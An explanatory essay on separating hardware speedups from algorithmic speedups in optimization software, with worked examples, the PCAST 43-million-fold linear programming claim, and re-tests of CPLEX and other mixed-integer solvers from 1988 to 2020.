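# Separating hardware gains from algorithmic gains in computing before deep learning

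## What it means to divide progress between hardware and algorithms

Computers solve many problems thousands or even millions of times faster than they did in the 1980s, because engineers built faster machines and because mathematicians and programmers found better algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, for the same tasks. The hardware gains are more familiar, mainly because of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular interval (every year in his first version, every two years in the usual one). Algorithmic gains get less attention, partly because they have no such simple yardstick. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure both kinds of gain in industrial planning, logic problems, the factoring of large numbers, chess and physical simulation. Some concluded that algorithms contributed as much as hardware,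 or more.

Every program runs on a machine, so nobody can observe the contribution of algorithms alone. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, describe hardware and algorithmic progress as "intertwined" and hard to separate.

The *total speedup* is the running time of the old program on the old machine divided by the running time of the new program on the new machine. The *hardware gain* is the factor by which a fixed program runs faster on the newer machine. The *algorithmic gain* is the factor by which the newer program does the same task faster, or with less computation, on a fixed machine. The term "algorithmic" is slightly generous, since a newer program also contains better engineering. In linear programming (finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints), Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical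 progress after 2001, and they mostly list improvements such as faster linear algebra routines and better preparation of the problem.

### Four running times

Suppose a task has these running times. The numbers are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 s | 50 s |
| New program | 100 s | 2 s |

The total speedup is 1,000 / 2 = 500. The old program gains a factor of 20 from the new machine, and the old machine gains a factor of 10 from the new program. Those two factors multiply to 200, which falls short of 500 by a factor of 2.5. That leftover is the *interaction*, the part of the total gain that appears only when the new program and the new machine come together:

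total speedup = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × interaction

500 = 20 × 10 × 2.5

If the new machine ran both programs 20 times faster than the old one, the interaction would be exactly 1. It differs from 1 when the new machine speeds up one program more than the other. For example, newer processors have several cores, extra instructions and 64-bit addressing, which allows programs to use more than four gigabytes of memory. An old program written for one core and 32 bits gains little or nothing from these features.

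The interaction can also fall below 1. The optimization programs that Koch and colleagues tested in 2022 became faster largely by examining fewer cases, while newer chips mostly offer more cores for examining many cases at once, so the extra cores help less when few cases remain. Two algorithmic improvements can overlap in the same way on the same machine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of improvements in language model training produced a combined gain of 7.9 times, while the product of their separate gains was 21.7.

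Ordinary percentages can't divide a speedup between hardware and algorithms, because the two gains multiply rather than add. In the example, the hardware gain of 20 is 4 percent of the total speedup of 500, but the other 96 percent does not correspond to the algorithmic gain. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the usual measure is the *log share*, the logarithm of one factor divided by the logarithm of the total speedup. Hardware's log share is log 20 / log 500, or about 48 percent, when its gain is measured with the old program. The new program takes 100 seconds on the old machine and 2 on the new one, a hardware gain of 50, which raises the share to log 50 / log 500, or about 63 percent.

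Both figures are valid. They differ because the interaction between hardware and algorithms, about 15 percent of the total, goes to whichever factor changes second. If the machine is upgraded first, the split is 48 percent hardware and 52 percent algorithms. If the program is upgraded first, it is 63 percent hardware and 37 percent algorithms. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which factor contributed more, using the same four running times.

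One remedy is to average over the possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, computation and data. In the example, the Shapley value gives hardware about 56 percent and algorithms 44. Leaving the interaction as a separate item instead gives hardware 48 percent, algorithms 37 and the interaction 15. Hardware leads by the same 11 points either way because the ratio between the two gains is the same as long as both are taken from the same corner of the table (20 is twice 10, and 50 is twice 25). Algorithms come out ahead here only if they receive at least about 13 of the interaction's 15 points.

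The corner from which the gains are measured also matters when they are multiplied. The hardware gain of the old program (20) times the algorithmic gain on the new machine (25) equals the total gain of 500, because the two steps form a path from one corner of the table to the opposite one. The product is too low (200) if both gains are measured from the old corner, and too high (1,250) if both are measured from the new corner.

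### Three ways to measure

Researchers rarely have all four running times. Most often, they run both generations of software on one machine, which isolates the algorithmic gain without requiring an old computer. Because that machine is usually modern, the result corresponds to the 25 in the example, not the 10.

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) combines separate estimates of algorithmic and hardware gains for *solvers*, which are programs for a stated class of mathematical problems. It cites a test of twelve consecutive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the same problems and the same computers, and puts the "machine-independent" gain of such solvers between 1991 and 2013 at a factor of 580,000. It multiplies this by a hardware gain of about 320,000 for 1993 to 2013 to get a combined gain of roughly 200 billion. The two periods differ slightly, and the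 product is correct only if an old solver would have gained the full 320,000 from the newer machines. If that solver could not use much of what the newer machines offered, 200 billion is too high.

Even when old and new solvers run on the same machine, the comparison can be biased. Developers tune new solvers on the public test problems, and Koch and colleagues concede that this probably overstates progress in their own 2022 comparison. Old software can also be hard to run. In *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2013) describe how a colleague recompiled SIP, a solver from the late 1990s, for a modern computer. Judging by the number of cases it examined, SIP repeated its old search on all but three problems, and it crashed on one of those three. A recompiled program also benefits from twenty years of better compilers, and researchers have to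 decide whether to count that gain as hardware, algorithm or neither.

A *time-leap test* runs new programs on old machines and old programs on new machines, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did with logic problems in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. In the example, the new program takes 100 seconds on the old machine and the old program takes 50 seconds on the new one, which is enough to show that hardware gained twice as much as algorithms. Working out the interaction between the two gains also requires the times for the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new machine.

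Testing new programs on an old computer is difficult in practice. Somebody must find a machine that still works and get modern software to run on it, and Koch and colleagues found no current versions of their solvers that would run on the old 32-bit machines. Every test problem must also fit into the old machine's memory, which rules out the largest problems, quite possibly the ones on which new programs have their greatest advantage. And developers write new programs for modern chips, so a new program may perform worse on an old machine than its algorithm could.

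For some fields, the only data are the best results from each year. Researchers can then assume a hardware trend, remove its effect from the record and credit algorithms with the rest, as Grace did in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). This method takes little work and can cover decades, but it is the weakest of the three designs because overestimating the hardware gain means underestimating the algorithmic gain, and vice versa. For example, researchers who knew only that the time for the task above fell from 1,000 seconds to 2 could assume a 20-fold hardware gain and find a 25-fold algorithmic gain, or assume a 50-fold hardware gain and find a 10-fold algorithmic gain.

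The remainder also includes the effect of everything else that changed, such as a bigger budget or a longer run on more machines. If the record is not measured in seconds, one must first estimate how much a doubling of computer speed changes the result in the unit the record uses. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point to chess and Go as cases where this estimate took a good deal of judgment.

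### Units

Running time is the easiest unit to work with, since "twice as fast" means the same thing everywhere. Chess programs are rated in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score. Elo points add where speedups multiply, so one can divide up a rise in points but cannot take its log share. Factoring records are measured in digits, and each further digit takes more work than the last. Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the unit. When a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines also doubles, but by Grace's account its Elo rating rises by the same amount each time.

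The choice of unit can create an interaction between hardware and algorithmic gains even when running times show none. If an old method sorts a list of *n* items in *n*² steps and a new one takes *n* log₂ *n* steps, then in a million steps the old method can sort 1,000 items and the new one about 63,000. On a machine 100 times faster, the old method can sort 10,000 items in the same time and the new one about 4.5 million. The new method's advantage in items sorted has grown from 63-fold to about 450-fold, but its advantage in running time on a list of fixed length has not changed, so the interaction measured in seconds is exactly 1.

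Competitions often count how many problems a program solves within a time limit, but this measure can greatly understate hardware gains. When the old SIP solver moved from a 167 MHz machine to a 3,333 MHz one, its typical running time dropped from 40.2 seconds to about 1.2, a roughly 30-fold hardware gain. Yet the number of problems it solved, out of 59, stayed almost the same. Koch and colleagues explained in 2013 that most problems in such collections are either easy, taking minutes at most, or out of reach, with few in between. A faster machine therefore finishes the easy ones sooner but leaves the others unsolved.

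### Problems that hit the time limit

A similar problem distorts averages of running time. Researchers stop each run after a time limit, say an hour. If the new program needs two seconds and the old one was still running when the hour ended, the exact speedup is unknown. In the 2013 paper, Koch and colleagues go through the options for handling such cases, none of which is good.

One way to compare two programs' speed is to drop every problem that either failed to solve. This favors the weaker program, because the average leaves out its worst failures. For example, a solver that can do only one trivial check would be as fast as any rival on the few problems where that check suffices, so no solver could beat it under this rule.

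One can instead record the time limit as the running time. The old program is then assigned 3,600 seconds however long it would have needed, so the measured speedup of 1,800 is only a lower bound. A longer limit would raise that number for every problem the old program still could not solve. Hernandez and Brown make the same point about a well-known solver comparison, in which a limit of 30,000 seconds made the early versions look stronger than they were.

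Some scoring rules penalize each failure by counting it as ten or a hundred times the time limit. In their 2022 study, Koch and colleagues calculated the "speedup" between old and new solvers on the same set of problems under several rules. The speedup was 37 with a one-hour limit and no penalty, 335 with a 24-hour limit and no penalty, and 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and a hundredfold penalty. They reported the speedup only for problems that both generations could solve, and separately counted the problems that only the new programs could solve. This seems the most honest treatment available, though it means that no single number describes the progress.

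Even when every run finishes, averages hide large differences between problems. Most of these studies use the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, which keeps a few very slow problems from dominating the result. On the test set that Koch and colleagues discuss in 2013, the three leading commercial solvers had nearly equal geometric means, yet on a single problem they could differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Hardware gains also vary from problem to problem, though less. One old solver ran about 21 times faster on a computer some twenty years newer, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47.

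AI forecasters became interested in separating the two kinds of progress because hardware gains need factories and money, while algorithmic gains need research, which AI systems might one day do themselves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the older solver studies as evidence that algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware. Forecasters also consider how the two interact. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the possibility that better algorithms help only at larger scales of computation, in which case rapid algorithmic progress alone would stall until computing power caught up.

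## Linear programming and the claim of a 43-million-fold speedup

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from a single linear program. In December 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988. In 2003 the same model took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. PCAST credited faster processors with a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms with about 43,000. This was its only worked example for the much broader claim that in many areas algorithms had improved performance far more than processor speed had.

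The blog *Algorithmic Game Theory* picked up the passage. In *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, the Slashdot user Relic of the Future repeated both factors but omitted that they came from one model. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), The New York Times also repeated the figures. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a later study of progress in algorithms, quotes the passage as an example of "bold claims".

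Set side by side, 43,000 and 1,000 make the contest look lopsided. The log share of algorithms is more modest:

log 43,000 / log 43,000,000 = 4.63 / 7.63 ≈ 61 percent

In fifteen years, faster processors doubled the speed about 10 times and better algorithms doubled it about 15 times. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for 39 percent of the speedup and algorithms for 61 percent.

### From 82 years back to 29.8 days

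PCAST got the example from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician at the Zuse Institute in Berlin. Grötschel drew on Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind the solver CPLEX in 1988 and later founded its competitor Gurobi. In his 2014 Tokyo talk, *Future perspectives of optimization*, Grötschel marked his slides on solver speedups "Courtesy Bob Bixby". One of them shows a 29,530-fold gain in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008, surely the same figure as the "roughly 30,000" that PCAST also attributed to him for those years. The talk came four years after PCAST's statement, so it can't prove where the 82-year figure came from, but Bixby's own slides come close to doing so.

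The model in Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on it, all on a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor:

| Version | Released | Running time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

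The month-long run actually took place, starting in Houston on 13 November 2002 and finishing in December. The slides log its progress from Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam.

The 82 years, by contrast, is almost certainly an extrapolation. If the old program needs 29.8 days on the new machine, and the new machine is 1,000 times faster, the old program would need 29,800 days, or 81.6 years, on the old machine. So Bixby measured the algorithmic gain directly, on the modern machine, and somebody later applied a round number for the hardware gain. With the factor of 1,600 that Bixby gives for machines between 1988 and 2004, the estimate would rise from 82 to 131 years, and algorithms' share of the total speedup, on a log scale, would fall from 61 to 59 percent.

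An ordinary computer of 1988 also probably lacked the memory to hold the model. A list with one eight-byte number for each variable takes about 13 megabytes, and a solver needs several such lists as well as the model itself. The IBM PC in a 1986 comparison of LP programs had 640 kilobytes. A machine that had to keep fetching data from disk might have taken far longer than 82 years, in which case the hardware gain for this model was well above 1,000 and the algorithms' share was lower.

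### What improved

All three runs used the same basic method, the primal simplex algorithm that George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the 43,500-fold gain came from improving that method. Over the same years, programmers also made two other methods practical, and these matter for the broader tests.

A toy problem shows how the methods differ. Grötschel (2014), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, uses a small version of the diet problem, one of the earliest linear programs. Suppose that beans and potatoes both cost 1 per unit. A unit of beans supplies 2 units of protein and 1 of carbohydrate, a unit of potatoes supplies 1 of protein and 2 of carbohydrate, and a person needs 3 of each nutrient. With *b* units of beans and *p* of potatoes, the task is:

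minimize *b* + *p*, subject to 2*b* + *p* ≥ 3, *b* + 2*p* ≥ 3, *b* ≥ 0, *p* ≥ 0

The diets that satisfy these constraints form a region with straight edges, and one of its corners is always a cheapest diet. The corners here are three potatoes (cost 3), three beans (cost 3) and one of each (cost 2).

**The simplex method** starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a cheaper neighboring corner until no neighbor is cheaper. From three potatoes it moves to one of each, where it stops because both neighboring corners cost more. In a large model, the program picks a variable to increase (called *pricing*), solves a system of linear equations to see how the other variables respond, and increases the chosen variable until another variable hits its limit. It then repeats this from the new corner. The total time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, and programmers worked to reduce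 both.

**Sparse linear algebra** reduces the computation in each step. In most real models a constraint involves only a few variables, so nearly all the coefficients are zero. LAU2, an airline's model for assigning aircraft to flights, has 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. Of its 29.7 million possible coefficients, only 101,377, about a third of one percent, are nonzero. A good solver stores and multiplies only those, and it solves the equations in an order that creates few new nonzeros. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) counts "vastly improved" linear algebra of this kind among the most important advances from around 1990.

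**Presolving** shrinks the model before the main algorithm starts. If a constraint fixes a variable at zero, the solver can delete both. It can also drop any constraint that the others already guarantee. Each deletion may make others possible, so the solver goes over the model repeatedly.

**The dual simplex method** comes at the answer from the other side. Every linear program has a mirror image, its *dual*. In the diet problem, the dual sets a price *u* for protein and a price *v* for carbohydrate, and it looks for the prices that make the required nutrients worth as much as possible without making either food worth more than it costs:

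maximize 3*u* + 3*v*, subject to 2*u* + *v* ≤ 1, *u* + 2*v* ≤ 1, *u* ≥ 0, *v* ≥ 0

The best prices are 1/3 each, for a total of 2, which equals the cost of the cheapest diet. The two totals are always equal when an optimum exists, and their equality proves that no cheaper diet is possible.

The primal simplex method keeps a valid diet while making it cheaper. The dual simplex method instead keeps valid prices, and its diet is too cheap to be valid until the end. It could start with no food, which costs 0 and violates both nutrient constraints. Fixing the protein shortage gives 1.5 units of beans at a cost of 1.5, which still leaves too little carbohydrate. Fixing that gives one unit of each food, at a cost of 2. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Bixby, 2003) describes the general step: choose a violated limit, solve a system of equations, use a ratio test to choose a replacement variable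 that keeps the prices valid, and solve a second system to update the solution. Carlton Lemke published the method in 1954, but for decades solvers used it almost only to re-solve slightly changed problems within mixed-integer programming.

**Interior-point or barrier methods** go through the middle of the region instead of around its edges. They add a penalty to the cost that grows without limit near the boundary, and then gradually reduce it. If one leaves out the limits on negative amounts, which don't matter here, the diet problem becomes:

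minimize *b* + *p* − μ [log(2*b* + *p* − 3) + log(*b* + 2*p* − 3)]

For any positive μ, the best point is *b* = *p* = 1 + μ. Setting μ = 1 gives two units of each food, μ = 0.1 gives 1.1 units, and the diet approaches the true optimum as μ approaches zero. Real barrier methods take a step or so toward the current best point and then reduce μ again, without fully solving each problem.

Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper prompted this work on barrier methods, which take few steps, though each step requires solving a large system of equations. In a crew-scheduling test for American Airlines, the barrier program OB1 took 9 to 33 steps on problems with up to 45,083 variables. A final stage, *crossover*, moves from the interior point to a corner, because mixed-integer programs need a corner to continue efficiently.

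LAU2 shows how much the choice of method can matter. In the account that Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, gives, an early CPLEX ran on the model for seven hours in 1987 on a Cray supercomputer without finding even one valid solution. The trouble was *degeneracy*: the simplex method can spend many steps exchanging variables without leaving the corner it is at. John Gregory of Cray Research then solved LAU2 in 1,200 seconds with OB1 and recommended giving up on simplex. Bixby guessed that the dual would be less degenerate, and he turned out to be right. He also adopted a pricing rule, *steepest edge*, which takes into account how far the solution must move for a given improvement. Later, CPLEX 3.0 gave these times on one Hewlett-Packard workstation:

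| Method | Time on LAU2 |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex, partial pricing | 27,765 s |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's pricing rule | 2,440 s |
| Barrier | 1,400 s |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 s |

The fastest method was about 100 times as fast as the slowest on the same machine and software version. The pricing rule alone made the dual simplex method 9 times faster.

Barrier methods could also gain speed from running on several processors at once. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built a barrier solver about 40 times faster than OSL, IBM's solver. Bixby attributed a factor of 3 to 4 to newer hardware, 4 to 5 to running on eight processors, and 3 to 4 to a better ordering of the equations. The eight-processor gain depended on both the hardware and the algorithm, since simplex methods could hardly have used such a machine. Bixby wrote in 2012 that attempts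 to parallelize them had met with "essentially no success".

### Tests on many models

*The Age of Optimization* claimed in 1994 that algorithms had mattered as much as computers over the previous decade. Bixby, who worked at ILOG, then the owner of CPLEX, published large-scale evidence in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002). Koch and colleagues report that he found "three orders of magnitude" of speedup from machines and another three from algorithms between 1987 and 2001.

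Bixby updated the comparison in 2004, and his later papers and slides repeat the results. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms sped up solving by a factor of 3,300 and faster machines by a factor of 1,600, for a total of about 5.3 million. A computation that once took two months now took one second. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52 percent of the speedup. The 2012 paper gives the product as 3,300 times 2,000, but its total of 5,280,000 is consistent only with 1,600.

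The algorithmic gain of 3,300 depends on a choice that Bixby calls debatable. He compared the old primal simplex code with the fastest of three new methods (primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier) on each model, but a user doesn't know beforehand which will be fastest. Someone with a single processor could run all three in turns and stop when one finished, which would take up to three times as long as running the fastest alone. In the worst case, the algorithmic gain would fall to 1,100, below the hardware gain of 1,600, and its log share would fall to 49 percent. A user with three processors would lose much less, but would be using more hardware. These tests suggest that algorithms contributed about as much as hardware, but they are too coarse to show which contributed more.

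The production-planning model behind the 43-million figure gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average model did. Gains varied widely between models even over short periods. According to Koch and colleagues, the average speedup over 677 models from 1997 to 2001 was only 2.3, while models with more than 500,000 constraints gained a factor of more than 20. The production-planning model shows that a 43,500-fold gain from algorithms is possible, and its runs are unusually well documented. But it is weak evidence of the gain a typical user saw, especially as people remember it because its result was so striking.

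The 3,300-fold software speedup also depends on its starting point. CPLEX 1.0, the first release of a program that grew out of Bixby's classroom code, may not have been the best solver of 1988, since mainframe programs had decades of development behind them. In the 1986 comparison, the PC program LINDO was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe code MPSX/370, although Bixby estimates that the mainframe itself was only about 15 times faster than the PC. That leaves a factor of about 11 for the software. The gap may have been different for CPLEX, but if the best mainframe code would have beaten CPLEX 1.0 on equal hardware, part of the 3,300 reflects a new program catching up with older ones.

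LP software improved greatly after the mid-1980s, when experts had believed it was about as good as it would get, but progress later stalled. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard LP algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and in 2022 he extended that period to about 2015. After that, simplex methods became roughly 3 times faster on large models. Bixby's account carries some weight because, as a founder of two solver companies, he has little reason to play down their progress.

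So the period from 1988 to 2004 favored algorithms, because it began just as barrier methods were emerging and ended as algorithmic progress stalled. If machines had become only another 10 times faster by 2015 and algorithms had not improved, the algorithms' share of the log speedup since 1988 would have dropped from 52 to 46 percent.

### Objections

Soon after the claim began to circulate, John D. Cook pointed out on his blog that the gain from a better algorithm depends on the size of the problem. If a new algorithm takes *N*² steps where the old one took *N*³, it is a thousand times faster on a problem of size 1,000 and a million times faster on a problem of size 1,000,000. Faster hardware speeds up both problems by roughly the same factor. Anyone can therefore make the algorithmic gain look as large as they like by testing on a large enough problem.

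This objection fits the production-planning model well. In the late 1980s Grötschel and a co-author struggled with linear programs of about 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables, which could take almost three hours to solve. A model with 401,640 constraints was a 2003 problem that few people in 1988 would have tried to solve. The gain on the problems people had in 1988 was probably much smaller, though LAU2, a fairly small model, also gained a great deal. Cook still thought it safe to say that algorithms had contributed more than hardware for very large linear systems with structure to exploit.

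A reader of another post by Cook objected to the factor of 1,000 for processors, arguing that much of the speedup came from memory. The reader said that computers can now keep huge problems in main memory, while older ones had to move small pieces of data to and from disk, which left their processors waiting much of the time. If the factor of 1,000 covers only processor speed, as PCAST's wording implies, it leaves out this part of the hardware gain.

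Larger memories also changed which algorithms people could use. The solver LP/90/94 ran in the 1960s on an IBM 7094 that had only tape for storage, which forced its mixed-integer search to follow each branch to the bottom before turning back. Bixby writes that the greater benefit of the larger IBM 360 machines was perhaps the chance to try ideas that had been unworkable before, rather than the extra speed. Running old and new programs on the same modern machine counts the gains from such ideas as entirely algorithmic, even though the ideas were unworkable without better hardware.

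## Mixed-integer programming and the re-test of solvers from 2001 to 2020

A linear program may recommend 1.33 aircraft for a route, which an airline can't use. *Mixed-integer programming* (MIP) requires some variables to take whole values, often 0 or 1 for a decision such as whether to close a factory. Bixby writes that MIP dominates practical optimization and that LP is its foundation. Algorithms also seem to have improved more in MIP than in LP, although the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers treat models that the old solvers never finished.

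### Searching for whole numbers

The diet problem needs only a small change to become a MIP. Suppose a person now needs 4 units of each nutrient, and shops sell beans (*b*) and potatoes (*p*) only in whole units:

minimize *b* + *p*, subject to 2*b* + *p* ≥ 4, *b* + 2*p* ≥ 4, with *b* and *p* whole and not negative

A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. This leaves a linear program, called the *relaxation*, whose optimum is 4/3 units of each food at a cost of about 2.67. No whole-number diet can cost less.

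Since *b* can't be 4/3, it must be either at most 1 or at least 2. *Branch and bound* makes two copies of the problem, adds one of these limits to each, and solves both relaxations. The first gives one unit of beans and two of potatoes, and the second gives two of beans and one of potatoes. Both solutions are whole and cost 3, so the search is over. In a larger model, the solutions usually still contain fractions, so the solver keeps splitting the problems, which produces a tree of linear programs called *nodes*. It discards any node whose relaxation costs at least as much as the best whole-number solution so far.

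*Cutting planes* are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Adding the two nutrient constraints gives 3*b* + 3*p* ≥ 8, so *b* + *p* is at least 8/3. Since *b* and *p* must be whole numbers, their sum must be at least 3. With the constraint *b* + *p* ≥ 3 added, the cheapest corners of the relaxation are the two whole-number diets, so the solver does not need to branch.

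Presolving works as it does in LP but can also use the fact that some variables must be whole numbers. For example, if *b* must be a whole number, a solver can tighten 2*b* ≤ 5 to *b* ≤ 2. *Heuristics* look for a decent solution quickly, without proving how good it is. Rounding 4/3 up gives two units of each food at a cost of 4, which isn't the best diet but lets the solver discard every node with a bound of 4 or more.

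The running time of a MIP solver is roughly the number of nodes times the time per node. Faster LP methods reduce the time per node, so MIP solvers benefit from much of the progress in LP. There is far more room to reduce the number of nodes, because fifty yes-or-no decisions allow about 10¹⁵ combinations and one good cut can rule out an enormous number of them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) describes models with 60 variables and 6 constraints that can be extremely hard, while some models with 100,000 variables take less than a minute to solve.

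For their 2022 study, Koch and colleagues timed nine models with old solvers on an 870 MHz Pentium III and with new solvers on a modern PC. Five of them show how differently the gains can arise:

| Model | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
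| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The search tree for air05 did not shrink, so its whole speedup came from processing each node faster. Newer solvers no longer need a search tree to solve the last two models.

### Twelve versions of CPLEX

In late 2007 Bixby recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11, and ran them on a bank of identical machines. He took the test models from a much larger library of real problems that had grown over almost twenty years. He calls his selection "representative" but does not explain how he made it. He reports using 1,892 models, but others give the number as 1,852, which is probably right.

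Each run had a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, Bixby took the models that at least one of the two had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer one's, and computed the geometric mean of the ratios. If a version had failed on a model, he used the time limit as its time. Version 2.1 was 3.1 times as fast as version 1.2. Version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times as fast as 2.1, which Bixby links to the maturing of the dual simplex method. The biggest jump, more than tenfold, came with version 6.5 in 1998.

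Much of the mathematics behind that jump was old. Ralph Gomory had published cutting planes for mixed-integer problems by 1960. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified commercial solvers to show that cuts and presolving could solve real models that had looked intractable. Yet the algorithms in commercial MIP codes stayed largely those of the 1970s, and Koch and colleagues recall in their 2013 paper that people thought general cuts like Gomory's were useless in practice. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team went through some thirty years of theory and implemented as much of it as they could, which Bixby called "mining the literature". Bixby and a colleague later switched off the types of cut one at a time. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* that removing Gomory's cuts hurt performance the most.

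This matters for extrapolating the trend, because a backlog of unused theory can be added to the code only once. On a graph of software releases, theory that mathematicians developed over several decades appears as progress made in 1998.

Bixby multiplied the speedups from the eleven steps together and got a total of more than 29,000. Nobody observed an average gain that large, which would have required nearly every model to go from hitting the 30,000-second time limit to taking about one second. Bixby describes the figure as "projected". According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi compared version 1.2 directly with version 11.0 on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speedup of only 67.9. Version 1.2 had solved 15 percent of the full set of 1,852 models, and version 11.0 had solved 67 percent.

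An invented example shows how the two numbers can be so far apart. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds and three successive versions of a solver run on two models:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Model B | over the limit | over the limit | 10 s |

Between versions 1 and 2, only model A counts, and it speeds up by a factor of 100. Between versions 2 and 3, A's speed stays the same and B speeds up by a factor of 100, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two gains gives a chained speedup of 1,000, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives a speedup of 100 for each model.

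The correct average depends on how long version 1 would have needed to solve model B. If version 2 cut B's time from 100,000 seconds to 1,000, the same speedup as for A, the true average speedup is 1,000-fold. If version 2 did not speed up B, and versions 1 and 2 would both have solved it just after the time limit, the true average is 100-fold. Chaining assumes that models too hard to time gained as much as the others. The direct comparison leaves out any gain beyond the time limit.

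Solvers tend to speed up more on hard models. In a comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, Bixby and others found an average speedup of about 12 over 758 models, but 528 for those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Part of that difference is an artifact of selection, because the models that took the older version longest include some on which it was slow only by chance. The true figure probably lies between 67.9 and 29,000.

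The range is wide enough to change whether algorithms or hardware contributed more. In *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch and colleagues extend the CPLEX record to version 12.2, put the algorithmic gain at 55,000, and estimate that solving MIPs became something like 100 million times faster in twenty years. That implies a hardware gain of about 1,800, or about 400 over the sixteen years of Bixby's test if machines improved at a steady pace. With a hardware gain of 400, algorithms account for 63 percent of the total speedup on a log scale using the chained figure, and 41 percent using Lodi's. The 580,000-fold gain in *Best Subset Selection*, quoted earlier, starts from the same twelve-version test.

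### The comparison of 2001 with 2020

In 2022, Koch and colleagues avoided chaining by running solvers from the start and end of a twenty-year period on the same eight-core PC with 64 gigabytes of memory. For each model, they kept the best time from each generation, as if someone had known in advance which solver would be fastest.

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| LP and MIP | CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) | CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 (2020), Xpress 8.11 (2020) |
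| LP only | MOSEK 3.2 (2003) | MOSEK 8.1 (2017), COPT 1.4 (2020) |

The 60 LP models came mostly from Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks at Arizona State University and from relaxations of MIP models. The 339 MIP models came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, the standard public collection. Koch and colleagues left out models that ran too quickly to time and MIP models that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. They gave the old solvers 24 hours. Both generations solved 56 of the LP models and 105 of the MIP models, and the average speedups cover only these. The average is a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every value before averaging and subtracts it afterwards, so that tiny values carry less weight.

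Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain separately. Besides the LP test that gave a factor of 21, they ran 16 network-flow problems with one part of CPLEX. The old and new versions took exactly the same number of steps, so this part had apparently not changed since 2000. The times listed in their slides on the study average 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 on the new PC. The new processor's clock was at most 5.4 times faster, so the remaining factor of almost 4 presumably came from faster memory and more work per clock cycle.

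| | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Total speedup | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| MIP | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

The LP result fits Bixby's account of a field that stalled after 2004, since algorithms' share had been 52 percent between 1988 and 2004. In MIP, a 50-fold gain over twenty years means algorithms became about 22 percent faster each year, against 16 percent for hardware. Lodi's figure of 67.9 corresponds to about 30 percent a year between 1991 and 2007, and Bixby's 29,000 to about 90 percent. The direct comparisons therefore suggest that progress slowed only moderately after the big jump of 1998, whereas comparing the 2022 result with Bixby's chain would suggest a collapse.

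The totals of 180 and 1,000 were calculated by multiplying the hardware and algorithmic gains, which were measured on different sets of models. The hardware tests included no MIPs. The nine models that Koch and colleagues timed on both machines have a geometric mean speedup of about 565. That is roughly comparable to 1,000, but nine hand-picked models with speedups from 33 to 43,725 are weak evidence for the total.

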